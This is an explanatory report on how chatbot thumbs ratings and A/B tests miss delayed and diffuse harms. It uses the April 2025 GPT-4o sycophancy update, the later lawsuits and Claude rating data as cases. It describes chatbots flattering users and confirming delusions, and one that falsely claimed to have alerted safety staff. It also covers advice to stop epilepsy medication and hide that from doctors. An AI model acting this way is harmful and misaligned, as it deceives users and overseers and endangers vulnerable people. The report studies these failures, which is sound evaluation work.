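# What chatbot user ratings miss: delayed and diffuse harms from model updates

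## What a chatbot rating records

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI are programs that answer written requests in ordinary language. Their developers change them often. Some changes retrain the language model that produces the answers. Others only edit the system prompt (the standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation) or fix a fault in the surrounding software. Any of these changes can cause a *regression*, which is a change for the worse in a chatbot's behaviour caused by the developer's own update, bug or prompt change.

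Developers look for regressions partly in what users do during a chat or just after it. Users click a thumb up or down, ask for the answer again, or pick one of two answers shown side by side. This *in-session feedback* arrives within minutes and takes little effort to collect, but users give it just after reading an answer, usually before acting on it. Some harms appear only after the conversation ends (*delayed harm*). Others are spread thinly over many people or fall on people other than the user, so no single report reveals them (*diffuse harm*). A developer who judges an update by its ratings can therefore release a regression even when the ratings hold steady or improve.

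### How an update reaches users

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published after the company withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model, describes the process in detail. Developers start with a base model that has already learned to continue text and train it on examples of good answers, some written by people and some by other models. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, scoring rules called reward signals grade them, and training makes the higher-scoring kind of answer more likely. The reward signals cover correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. OpenAI tests many small adjustments separately and then combines them into one candidate. GPT-4o went through five major updates of this sort in its first year.

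The candidate then goes through stored test questions and safety tests, and staff chat with it to get a feel for its behaviour. If it passes, OpenAI runs an *A/B test*, which randomly gives users one of two versions and compares what they do. It measures thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use. User opinion can thus affect a model twice, as a reward in training and as a measure before release. If users favour some answers for a bad reason, training makes those answers more common, and they then make the model look better in the A/B test.

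Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report an experiment at Meta in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. They list several signals that a chat company could use, including whether the user continues the conversation, the mood of the next message, and whether the user comes back the next day. They chose the heart emoji that Meta AI users can attach to an answer. They trained a model to predict hearts, used its predictions as one of three rewards, and randomly gave users either the old chatbot or one of two new versions. Each version answered at least a million prompts. The old version received roughly 1,000 hearts per million prompts (0.1%), and the version trained hardest for hearts received roughly 1,280 (0.128%). The milder version gained about 97 hearts per million prompts over the old one, and the 95% confidence interval only just excluded zero. That interval is probably too narrow,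 because the calculation treats every prompt as independent when one user may send dozens.

### Who rates, and how often

Very few users click the rating buttons. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) sampled 40,000 sessions from a large Chinese assistant and found 65 thumbs-down clicks, or 0.16%, along with 10,337 cases of users repeating a request and 4,773 of users rewording one. Ratings are also rare in other products, although each team counts something slightly different. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied professional programmers using an internal chat tool at Google in spring 2025 and found thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings on 0.6% of turns and in 2% of conversations. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) found ratings on under 2% of the reports that its literature-search assistant wrote.

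Users who leave ratings are self-selected. In *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (2026), a study of an assistant that guides people through recipes and home repairs, the ratings of 5,000 conversations cluster at one and five on a five-point scale, which suggests that people mostly rate after a strong experience. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) argues that dissatisfied users are far more likely to give feedback than satisfied ones. It cites one deployment where raw feedback put quality at 34% and a corrected estimate put it at 83%. The 83% seems to come from a correction method, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

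The direction of the skew is hard to establish for any given product. If a thousand conversations receive 20 thumbs up and 20 thumbs down, perhaps half the users were satisfied and 4% of each group clicked. Or perhaps 800 were satisfied and 2.5% of them clicked, while 10% of the 200 dissatisfied users did. The counts are the same in both cases. Morandi and Viswanathan describe the general problem. For each topic, a developer knows how many users rated and how many of those ratings were positive, but doesn't know the true share of satisfied users or the separate rates at which satisfied and dissatisfied users respond. They address this by adding outside knowledge of how people use the buttons. In simulations, their method came within 4 to 13 percentage points of the true figure, while the plain average missed by 25 to 43.

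Selection bias matters less when a developer compares two versions of the same product, since the same sort of people click in both. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which draws on thumbs data from Anthropic's chatbot Claude, takes this view. It warns against comparing rates in rated chats with rates in ordinary traffic, but treats trends within the rated chats as informative. That seems right as far as it goes, but no reweighting can correct for harm to satisfied users. Morandi and Viswanathan try to estimate the share of conversations that a person would call satisfactory, which can include conversations that harm the user.

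### Four ways a harm escapes a rating

The simplest case is a harm the user does not notice. A freelancer asks whether she may deduct part of her rent from her taxes. The chatbot wrongly tells her no, in a clear and friendly paragraph. She clicks thumbs up, pays a few hundred pounds too much and never finds out. In *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 regular chatbot users and identified four barriers to giving good feedback, one of which was the difficulty of verifying an answer. A small check in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) is consistent with this. Of 50 cases, 12 had answers containing factual claims, and nine of those 12 had at least one error. In two cases the user had picked the option with the most mistakes.

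A harm may also *come later*. A new runner asks for a training plan, likes how ambitious it is and rates it well. In the fifth week he gets a stress fracture. He rated the plan honestly based on what he knew, but the conversation had long ended by the time he was injured. Evidence of the injury would be an *outcome signal*, which is evidence of what happened to a person after the chat rather than what they thought of the answer.

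Sometimes the harm falls on someone other than the user. A customer asks a chatbot to sharpen his restaurant review, and it adds a remark about dirty kitchens that he never made. He posts the review, and the restaurant's owner loses bookings. She can't rate the chatbot's response because she wasn't in the conversation.

Lastly, *the user may welcome the behaviour that causes the harm*. Suppose a woman describes a quarrel with her sister and asks whether she is right to break off contact. The chatbot agrees without asking what the sister might say, and the woman clicks thumbs up because it agreed. The chatbot's reply is an example of *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user when that is not warranted. Users can also reward help that the chatbot should have withheld. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reports, based on a manual review of chat logs,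 that users tend to praise a model when it does not refuse an improper request. Many of the prompts that drew praise were attempts to talk the model out of its safety rules, and the praise served as encouragement.

One conversation can fit several of these descriptions, and the sister's case fits three. The main difference for ratings is that a harm the user cannot see leaves the rating about where it would have been anyway, while one that comes from something the user enjoys can raise it.

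### What happens to the average

The *thumbs-up rate* is the share of rated conversations or answers that received a thumbs up. We can use simple algebra to calculate how much this rate changes when a harm becomes more common.

Sort harmful conversations into types and number them k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Type k makes up a share pₖ of all conversations and has a thumbs-up rate of uₖ. Ordinary conversations make up the remainder and have a rate of u₀. If users are equally likely to rate every type, the overall rate U is the weighted average:

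U = (1 − Σpₖ)u₀ + Σpₖuₖ = u₀ + Σpₖ(uₖ − u₀)

Suppose an update changes how common each type is and leaves the rate within each type alone. Subtracting the old U from the new one removes the first u₀, and what remains is

ΔU = Σ Δpₖ(uₖ − u₀)

Each harm therefore changes the average rating by the change in its share multiplied by the gap between its rating and the ordinary one. When the harm is rare, the change in share is tiny. When users do not mind the behaviour, the gap is close to zero, and when they like it, an increase in its share raises the average rating.

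Suppose there is one harmful type of conversation, and an update raises its share of all conversations from 0.1% to 0.3%. Users give these conversations a thumbs up 85% of the time, compared with 80% for ordinary ones. Then ΔU is 0.002 × 0.05 = 0.0001, so the overall thumbs-up rate rises by 0.01 percentage points, from 80.005% to 80.015%. On a service with ten million conversations a day, the number of harmful ones rises from 10,000 to 30,000 a day.

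No A/B test of ordinary size could detect that change. With a thumbs-up rate near 80%, a difference of 0.01 percentage points would need about 123 million rated conversations in each arm to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Even then, the developer would read the result as a small improvement. In the Claude data, the thumbs-up share fell from 75.7% in October 2024 to 73.4% in November, a change 230 times as large.

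Ratings can miss rare harms even when users dislike them. If only 20% of the harmful conversations in the example got a thumbs up, the overall rate would now fall, but only by 0.12 percentage points. Detecting that drop would take about 850,000 rated conversations per arm, or more than 40 million conversations per arm if users rate 2% of them.

Both assumptions in the formula are questionable. Users may not rate every type of conversation equally often. If they were three times as likely to rate the harmful ones, the average in the first example would still rise, but by roughly 0.03 points instead of 0.01. The assumption of fixed rates is more doubtful, because an update usually changes the tone of every conversation. If a friendlier tone raised u₀ by one point, the effect would be a hundred times larger than the one in the first example. Something similar happened in Meta's experiment. The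 version with 28% more hearts had a more cheerful tone, but it scored 16% lower on helpfulness than the old version, and its rate of safety violations on test prompts was 12.7%, compared with 11.4% for the old version.

A developer who wanted to detect the tripling would have to measure pₖ directly by sorting conversations into harmful and harmless, because thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone don't show which conversations were harmful.

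### Where ratings work well

Ratings are still useful for catching faults that a user can see on the screen, and they do so quickly and cheaply. According to OpenAI, a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Hong and colleagues had a language model label the causes of 1,000 cases of negative feedback, and people checked the resulting categories. Long-winded or repetitive answers accounted for 34.3%, unfinished tasks for 24.8%, misread requests for 11.5%, and ignored instructions or broken formatting for 2.8%. If an update cut answers off halfway or scrambled every table, uₖ would be very low and pₖ large, so the formula would give a big drop.

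Refusals are visible too, but the evidence on how much users punish them is mixed. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) cites work by Pasch that found a substantial penalty for refusals on ethical grounds, and Han and colleagues found that their heart-predicting model gave lower scores to appropriate refusals. In the chat logs behind *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, by contrast, feedback tended to follow poor answers more than refusals. Refusals account for under 1% of the complaints in *UXBench*, but its developers had already removed unsafe conversations, so that figure is probably too low. An update that made a chatbot refuse harmless requests would very likely show up in thumbs ratings, but a justified refusal may also get a thumbs-down.

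User ratings capture only some factual errors. Such errors caused 11.0% of the complaints in *UXBench*, and these were presumably the ones users could recognise. Programmers can often spot mistakes because faulty code tends to fail when they run it, but Nam and colleagues caution that a developer may be satisfied with an answer that is plausible but subtly incorrect. Meta's model for predicting hearts did that job well but was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, which suggests that hearts reveal little about truth. Given one answer that had earned a heart and one that had not, the model ranked the first higher about 85% of the time, and its scores closely tracked the real change in hearts across ten versions of the chatbot (a correlation of 0.95).

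## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within a week. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of OpenAI's two posts explaining what had gone wrong. Users in the company's A/B test had seemed to like the new version, but it was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people and, by OpenAI's account, also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

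### Five days in April

OpenAI rolled out the update between Thursday 24 April and Friday 25 April. Staff monitored early usage, user feedback and internal signals over the next two days, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as they wanted. Late that night they edited the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the problem. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

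The longer of the two posts, dated 2 May, lists several changes in the update, including a new reward based on thumbs ratings, changes to how ChatGPT uses its memory of a user, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs reward probably amplified the shift. *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) suggests a mechanism in which a model trained on several rewards at once improves fastest on whichever is easiest to raise. This is an outsider's inference, since OpenAI has not said how much weight each reward carried.

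### What each check could see

OpenAI's stored test questions cover mathematics, coding, chat quality, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. The safety tests mostly checked whether the model would help a malicious user do harm, although some covered high-stakes questions about suicide or health. A model that praises a bad business plan could pass all of these tests. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, even though its published rules for model behaviour discouraged it and staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Some of its researchers were also studying emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

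OpenAI reports that before launch, some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, and that some worried more about its tone and style than about sycophancy as such. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that included interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes a more explicit warning. Three of the employees said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had opened a discussion channel specifically about the new version's sycophancy. The team thought the model was too eager to validate users and keep them talking. In both accounts, testers raised a concern and OpenAI launched the update anyway.

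Staff narrowed many candidates down to a handful and compared them in an A/B test on some users. Users preferred the answers from a version that staff called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily, four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI considered whether a few testers' impressions justified holding back an update with good test results, and chose to launch because of the positive signals from users. It has since called this the wrong decision.

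None of the A/B measures could have distinguished a helpful model from one that was drawing some people into a delusion. Users give thumbs ratings and make side-by-side choices too early to reveal the difference. The daily return rate covers more than a single session, but people who have come to depend on the chatbot also return every day, so growing dependence would have counted in HH's favour.

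An A/B test also compares a new version only with the one it would replace. Here that was presumably the version released in late March, which staff called GG. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later wrote that the "last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. If GG was already harming people, that harm would have been part of the baseline, and the test could have detected only a change from it. A model can drift a long way over several updates if each version is compared only with the last.

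The lack of monitoring for distress may have been a bigger obstacle than the size of the test. If OpenAI had put 100,000 users in each arm, and 0.07% of those on the old version had shown possible signs of psychosis or mania (the share the company later estimated across ChatGPT), that would have been 70 people. A rise to 105 on the new version during the test would be unlikely to be due to chance (the difference is about 2.6 standard errors). But OpenAI would have had to count these users to notice the rise. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, its investigators were then looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and the company was not yet searching conversations for self-harm or distress. Detecting a harm that took months to develop would also have required a longer test.

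Lambert rejects the suspicion, held by some in the field, that OpenAI made the model flatter people on purpose. He attributes the launch to a habit of trusting what can be measured over what testers sense, and reports that the people who train chatbots' behaviour at the leading companies don't think about user retention. According to the later reporting, however, the return rate had become an important measure for the team in charge of ChatGPT. These accounts could both be true if the people who train a model ignore retention but the people who choose between finished versions still pick the one that retains more users.

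### Whether the quick reversal shows that feedback worked

OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days after the rollout started, partly because of user feedback. The case can therefore be read as a success, since the public caught a problem that the A/B test had missed.

That reading is largely right about the flattery. Users complained at once that ChatGPT was praising them excessively and calling them geniuses. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot answered that it "has potential". Anyone can see immediately what is wrong with that reply, without special knowledge. A user can also post it online, and other people will then start looking for the same fault in their own chats. Thumbs ratings don't spread this way. OpenAI has not said how much of its decision rested on ratings and how much on written complaints or staff impressions,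 so the ratings may have helped once everyone had the new version.

It is less clear why the A/B users had liked the same model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe the critics as OpenAI's most vocal users, who may not be typical. Lambert raises the possibility that the new version was a better assistant for most requests and failed mainly at personal reflection and debate. In that case, the favourable A/B test average was accurate but still a poor basis for the decision.

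OpenAI also went back only one version, to GG, which it described as more balanced. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was sycophantic too, but that the company kept it because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. The complaints led OpenAI to remove only the sycophancy that stood out compared with the previous week's model.

Users who enjoyed the attention had little reason to complain. In March, a month before the update, Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, said that these emails first alerted OpenAI to the new behaviour. The people who sent this evidence of a problem would probably have given the chatbot a thumbs up.

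### Harms that surfaced over weeks and months

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had a mental health crisis during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Reporters find such cases through families, lawyers and support groups, so the count does not measure how common the crises were. It also cannot be used to work out how many would have happened without the chatbot.

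One of the best-documented cases is that of Allan Brooks, a father of three in Ontario who had used ChatGPT since 2023 for recipes and emails. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) dates the start of his trouble to 6 May 2025, eight days after OpenAI began restoring the old version. For about three weeks, Brooks believed that he and the chatbot had discovered a revolutionary mathematical theory. His lawyers say that he asked ChatGPT more than 50 times whether it was telling him the truth, and that it reassured him every time. Another chatbot, Google's Gemini, helped him give up the belief (Fortune, 2025).

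Any rating Brooks gave during those weeks would probably have been good. Once he understood what had happened, he tried to report it. According to the Social Media Victims Law Center (2025), one of the organisations behind his lawsuit, ChatGPT falsely claimed to have alerted OpenAI's safety staff, and OpenAI at first sent an automated reply to his own emails. A support agent eventually acknowledged "a critical failure in the safeguards". The information therefore reached OpenAI by email, after the harm, and only because Brooks persisted.

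Brooks is one of seven people whose cases lawyers filed in California on 6 November 2025. *He was 17 and asked ChatGPT for help* (Ortutay, 2025) reports that four of the seven died by suicide. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT began as a neutral tool for homework, recipes or work and became a confidant that fed delusions, isolated people from their families and in some cases encouraged suicide. Their claims concern GPT-4o as OpenAI first released it in May 2024, not the April 2025 update. They allege that the company squeezed months of safety testing into one week, and that the model's memory, imitation of empathy and sycophancy fostered dependence.

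OpenAI called the situations "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it was reviewing the filings. It has denied responsibility in an earlier suit by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who began talking with ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and died in April. In that case, OpenAI attributed the harm at least partly to Raine's misuse of the product, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, which also lists suits over killings by ChatGPT users.

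*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes separate suits that eight US states filed on 14 October 2026, after Florida filed one in June. The states cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI tried to manipulate users and make them dependent. Private plaintiffs also filed new cases that week. Two of them allege that several months of psychological manipulation by ChatGPT left them with psychosis, according to *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (IT-Online, 2026), but it is unclear which version of the chatbot they were using.

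A suit from late October 2026 concerns GPT-4o. The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer, allege that the model advised her to reduce and then stop her epilepsy medication and encouraged her to hide this from her doctors. She died in February 2026, a day before OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. The company told reporters that the case involved an older version and that newer models are better at recognising urgent situations, according to Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026). The New York Times obtained the chats. It counted at least 158 times that Wan told the chatbot she was anxious about coming off the drug, according to The Insider's *ChatGPT помог женщине с эпилепсией тайно от врача отказаться от лекарства*. A search of the conversations for distress could have found those messages, which a thumbs-up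 rate could not reveal.

The dates show how little of this belongs to the April version, which was fully live for only a few days.

| Event | Date | Relation to the April version |
|---|---|---|
| Emails to Altman about wondrous conversations | March 2025 | Came before it |
| Raine's conversations about suicide | From March 2025 | Began before it |
| Public complaints about flattery | From 25 April 2025 | Directly about it |
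| Brooks's delusion | From 6 May 2025 | Began after the rollback |
| Three of the deaths in the November 2025 suits | June to August 2025 | Came after the rollback |
| Wan's death | February 2026 | Came about nine months after the rollback |

The flattery that users complained about that weekend can be tied to the April version with confidence. The update may also have worsened existing crises or persuaded someone to do something rash, but none of these accounts isolates such an effect. The delusions and the dependence are evidence about GPT-4o across several versions. They matter for April mainly because they show which harms the release process could not detect, before and after that update.

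### What the donated chat logs add

Court filings select the most damaging passages. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) uses much fuller records, with 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Nineteen people who reported psychological harm, or their families, provided the logs. A language model checked each message against 28 descriptions, such as "the user expresses suicidal thoughts" or "the chatbot claims to be sentient". The researchers also labelled 560 of the messages themselves, and the model's labels matched those of the human majority 77.9% of the time.

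The chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70% of their messages (the paper elsewhere gives more than 80%). In 37.5% of messages, they told users that they or the conversation had grand significance. The researchers verified 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm, and the chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of those cases.

The most relevant finding for anyone judging updates by usage is that after a message in which either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation ran on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Moore and colleagues present this as a correlation. The romance may keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed may both talk longer and declare their love. Either way, the worrying conversations make up a disproportionate share of the time people spend with the product.

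The logs can't show how often ordinary users have such conversations, because the study excluded logs without signs of delusion. They are also weak evidence about any single model. GPT-4o accounts for 81.0% of the chats and GPT-5 for 11.8%, but GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default for well over a year, so it would dominate almost any collection from that period. The researchers could not identify the model for nine of the 19 people. They found that GPT-5 continued to show sycophancy and delusions, but had too little data to say whether it did better or worse.

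### When users protested against a safer model

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the advocacy group Common Sense Media compared the two models and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, although it still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. Some users said the new model was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend. They protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days.

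*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts with that hashtag from 6 to 14 August. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% described depending on it for work. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who write for an audience may exaggerate their grief. Some users also found GPT-5 less creative or less reliable, and Lai concludes that much of the anger came from losing the choice of model without warning. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) found that Japanese and English posts differed greatly in how quickly users began to express loss, so how strong the protest appeared depended on which users' posts one read.

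The protest continued for months. From September, OpenAI sometimes switched models partway through sensitive or emotional conversations, regardless of which model the user had chosen. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 #keep4o posts up to March 2026 and argues that developers should treat such accounts as information about how a change affects people. Others see the users' attachment as a warning sign; *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's concern that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. These views are compatible, since a person can lose something valuable that also put them at risk.

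The August protest weakens the optimistic reading of April. Both times, users objected publicly and OpenAI reversed course within days. In April they wanted less flattery, and in August many wanted the warmer model back. A developer looking only at the volume of complaints could not tell which of the two changes had made users safer.

Usage figures, like the August protest, suggested that the safer model appealed less to users. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, announced a "Code Orange" to all employees, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. He wrote that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. By then OpenAI had also begun to let customers choose a friendlier personality. HH had won its A/B test partly because people came back more often, and GPT-5 looked disappointing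 on a similar measure.

### OpenAI's later changes to its launch checks

In its 2 May post, OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems, including hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality faults, block a launch even when the A/B results look good. It said it was adding sycophancy tests to the launch process and would give testers' impressions more weight. It also planned better A/B measures, a trial phase for volunteers before some releases, and release notes that list known limitations. In the shorter post, it said it would revise how it uses feedback, giving heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

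The sycophancy tests and the power to block a launch most directly address what went wrong in April. With them, a tester who felt that the model was off would have had a measurement to cite and a rule that allowed the launch to be blocked. The volunteer phase would probably catch obvious flattery sooner, but volunteers who comment on a new model's style may not notice that they are becoming dependent on it. Long-term satisfaction scores could also stay high for a long time while a user came to harm, since Brooks was convinced for about three weeks and some GPT-4o users remained devoted to the model for months.

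OpenAI also began to look for some harms directly. By November 2025 it was searching conversations for discussion of suicide and self-harm, encouraging users to take breaks during long sessions, and alerting parents if their children indicated plans to harm themselves. These measures operate after release, but OpenAI could in principle use the same kind of search during an A/B test to count such conversations, which the April test did not do.

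It is uncertain how strictly OpenAI applied the new launch checks in 2026. In the two posts, it set no pass mark for sycophancy and no deadlines. Newer models seem to behave better. Researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London reported in April 2026 that GPT-4o tended to support users' delusions, whereas GPT-5.2 interrupted such conversations and advised the user to seek help, according to The Insider. Better training could explain that improvement even if OpenAI has not changed how it decides whether to launch a model. The states that sued in October 2026 allege that the company still rushes from one release to the next with too little safety testing.

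## How Claude users rated conversations that could harm them

The accounts of GPT-4o suggest that people would have given some harmful conversations a thumbs up, but none of them includes the ratings. Anthropic has ratings for hundreds of thousands of conversations with Claude. Two of its researchers and two outside colleagues used these ratings in *Who's in Charge?*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. They had a language model identify conversations that could harm the user, then checked how users had rated them.

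### Three kinds of disempowerment potential

The paper defines a person as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about the world are false, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. A chat log rarely shows whether any of this has happened, because researchers can't see what the user values and seldom see what the user does next. The team therefore mainly measured *disempowerment potential*, the risk that a conversation will distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions.

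In its summary of the study, Anthropic gives the example of a user in a troubled relationship who asks whether their partner is manipulative. If Claude simply agrees, the user may come to believe something false (*reality distortion*). If Claude tells the user to put self-protection before communication, the user may adopt that priority in place of one they actually hold (*value judgment distortion*). If Claude drafts a confrontational message that the user sends unchanged, the user may have done something they would not have done alone (*action distortion*).

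A conversation can have the potential to harm a user without harming them. The paper compares this potential to the position of a doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicine and shapes how the patient understands the illness. Whether the patient ends up worse off depends on how the doctor uses that position.

### How a model labelled the conversations

The main sample was 1,499,397 conversations that people had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. A lightweight model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened out conversations with no obvious bearing on the question, such as requests to debug code, and those in which the user had malicious aims. That left 110,233 conversations, or 7.35% of the sample. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, graded each of the three kinds of potential in every remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. For reality distortion, for example, letting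 a mistaken statistic pass is mild, while confirming a delusion is severe. Where the potential was at least moderate, the model also looked for signs that harm had occurred. To protect privacy, the researchers worked from summaries of groups of conversations.

Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%), compared with about 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Moderate potential was more common, at about 1 in 245 for reality distortion, 1 in 210 for value judgments and 1 in 113 for actions. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software.

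These rates are rough. In a check on 50 conversations, Opus matched human labels exactly 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. That sample is too small to show how often Opus wrongly flags something this rare. If it wrongly graded 1% of the screened conversations as severe, those errors would amount to 0.074% of all conversations, nearly all of the measured rate for reality distortion. The screening step also missed some cases. In a test on 5,000 conversations, it discarded about 12% of those that Opus flagged as moderate or severe. Outsiders can't normally check such results, although Anthropic has let three outside institutions run their own studies with the same analysis tool.

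Users in the flagged conversations had mostly asked for the kind of response Claude gave. They described a suspicion and Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED", or they asked what to text someone and Claude supplied the wording, the emojis and the time to send it. In a separate analysis of people seeking personal guidance, Anthropic found sycophancy in 25% of conversations about relationships. Overall, sycophancy was twice as common when the user pushed back (18% compared with 9%).

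### How users rated the flagged conversations

The ratings come from a different sample. When a Claude user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, Anthropic receives the conversation up to that point and keeps it longer than an ordinary chat. The team ran the same models on 563,612 of these conversations from October 2024 to November 2025. Users gave 79.8% of them a thumbs up.

Conversations with moderate or severe potential had a thumbs-up rate above that baseline. This was true of all three kinds and across topics. The baseline was already close to 80%, so the gap can't exceed about 20 percentage points. But with any gap in this direction, an update that produced more of these conversations would slightly raise the overall thumbs-up rate.

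Part of the gap may come from timing. The thumbs-up rate and the share of flagged conversations both rose during the period, so flagged conversations came disproportionately from months when users gave higher ratings overall. If the flagged share tripled from June 2025 onwards, this timing effect alone would put flagged conversations more than a point above the baseline, even if users rated them no higher than other conversations within each month. The paper describes a check by topic but not by month.

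The data have other limits. Users rate a whole conversation, so a thumbs up might be for a useful answer twenty messages before the bad advice. The data also don't show what the same user would have thought of a more careful reply. Someone who liked hearing that her partner was "toxic" might have liked a balanced answer just as much. The researchers infer only that if users had noticed these behaviours and disliked them, the ratings should have been lower.

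Another experiment in the paper compares different answers to the same request, but the judge is a *preference model*, which predicts which of two answers people would prefer and, like Meta's predictor of hearts, supplies a reward in training. The team generated 360 prompts that invited a disempowering answer and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 answers to each. Disempowering answers were about as common among those that Anthropic's preference model scored highest as among all the answers. Training on those scores would therefore not encourage such answers much, but it would not get rid of them either. Anthropic had trained this preference model to reward honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, which may be why its scores did not favor disempowerment as users' thumbs ratings did.

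### Conversations with signs of actual harm

The pattern changed when the model found signs that harm had occurred.

| Kind | Thumbs-up rate with moderate or severe potential | Thumbs-up rate with signs of actual harm | What counted as a sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Above baseline | Above baseline | The user clearly adopted a false belief because of the chat |
| Value judgment distortion | Above baseline | Well below baseline | The user took on a value from the chat and regretted it |
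| Action distortion | Above baseline | Well below baseline | The user acted on the chat's guidance and regretted it |

Such signs were rare. In the December sample, 0.048% of conversations showed a user adopting a false belief and 0.018% showed a user regretting an action, while the model found no regretted value judgments. In one group of about 50 cases, users had come to believe in things like coordinated police surveillance. Some had ended relationships or lost money, and most still held the belief. In another group of about 50, users had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude wrote or coached. Many regretted it at once, including one who commented, "It wasn't me."

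The way the labels were defined partly explains the split in the ratings. A conversation counted as actual action or value judgment distortion only if the user expressed regret, and people who have just expressed regret seldom click thumbs up. For false beliefs, a remark such as "thanks for opening my eyes" counted as evidence, so that label tends to select satisfied users. The value judgment result deserves the least weight because the researchers found no true example to test that label on.

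Users whom Claude had misled into false beliefs tended to rate the conversation well, even though some had suffered as a result. Someone who lost a partner after sending a message Claude wrote knows that something went wrong, but someone who now falsely believes that the neighbours are spying on them thinks that Claude helped. In-session feedback therefore captures only the harm that users recognise.

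Even a harm that the user recognises counts as actual only if it comes to light before the rating, because the models read each conversation separately and only up to that point. A user who regretted sending a message must therefore have sent it, seen how it went and returned to the same chat before rating. Such ratings are close to *hindsight ratings*, which people give after learning how the advice turned out. If the same user had clicked just after Claude wrote the message, the conversation would have counted only as potential harm, quite possibly with a thumbs up. Many people never return to tell a chatbot that its advice failed, so the paper treats its counts of actual harm as a probable lower bound.

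### The rise in flagged conversations from June 2025

The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential grew over the period and increased sharply around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. Signs that users had adopted false beliefs climbed to about 1% of rated conversations in August, then fell partway back. Meanwhile, the thumbs-up rate rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later, so Claude appeared to be improving if judged by its ratings. The flagged conversations could account for fewer than three of those eight percentage points, even if users had given every one a thumbs up.

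The increase came at about the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but *Who's in Charge?* does not attribute it to them. The increase was gradual, over several months, whereas a new model alone should have caused a sudden jump at its release. Anthropic also reports that sycophancy has been declining across generations of its models. If the new models did cause the increase, they introduced a regression that users rated favorably.

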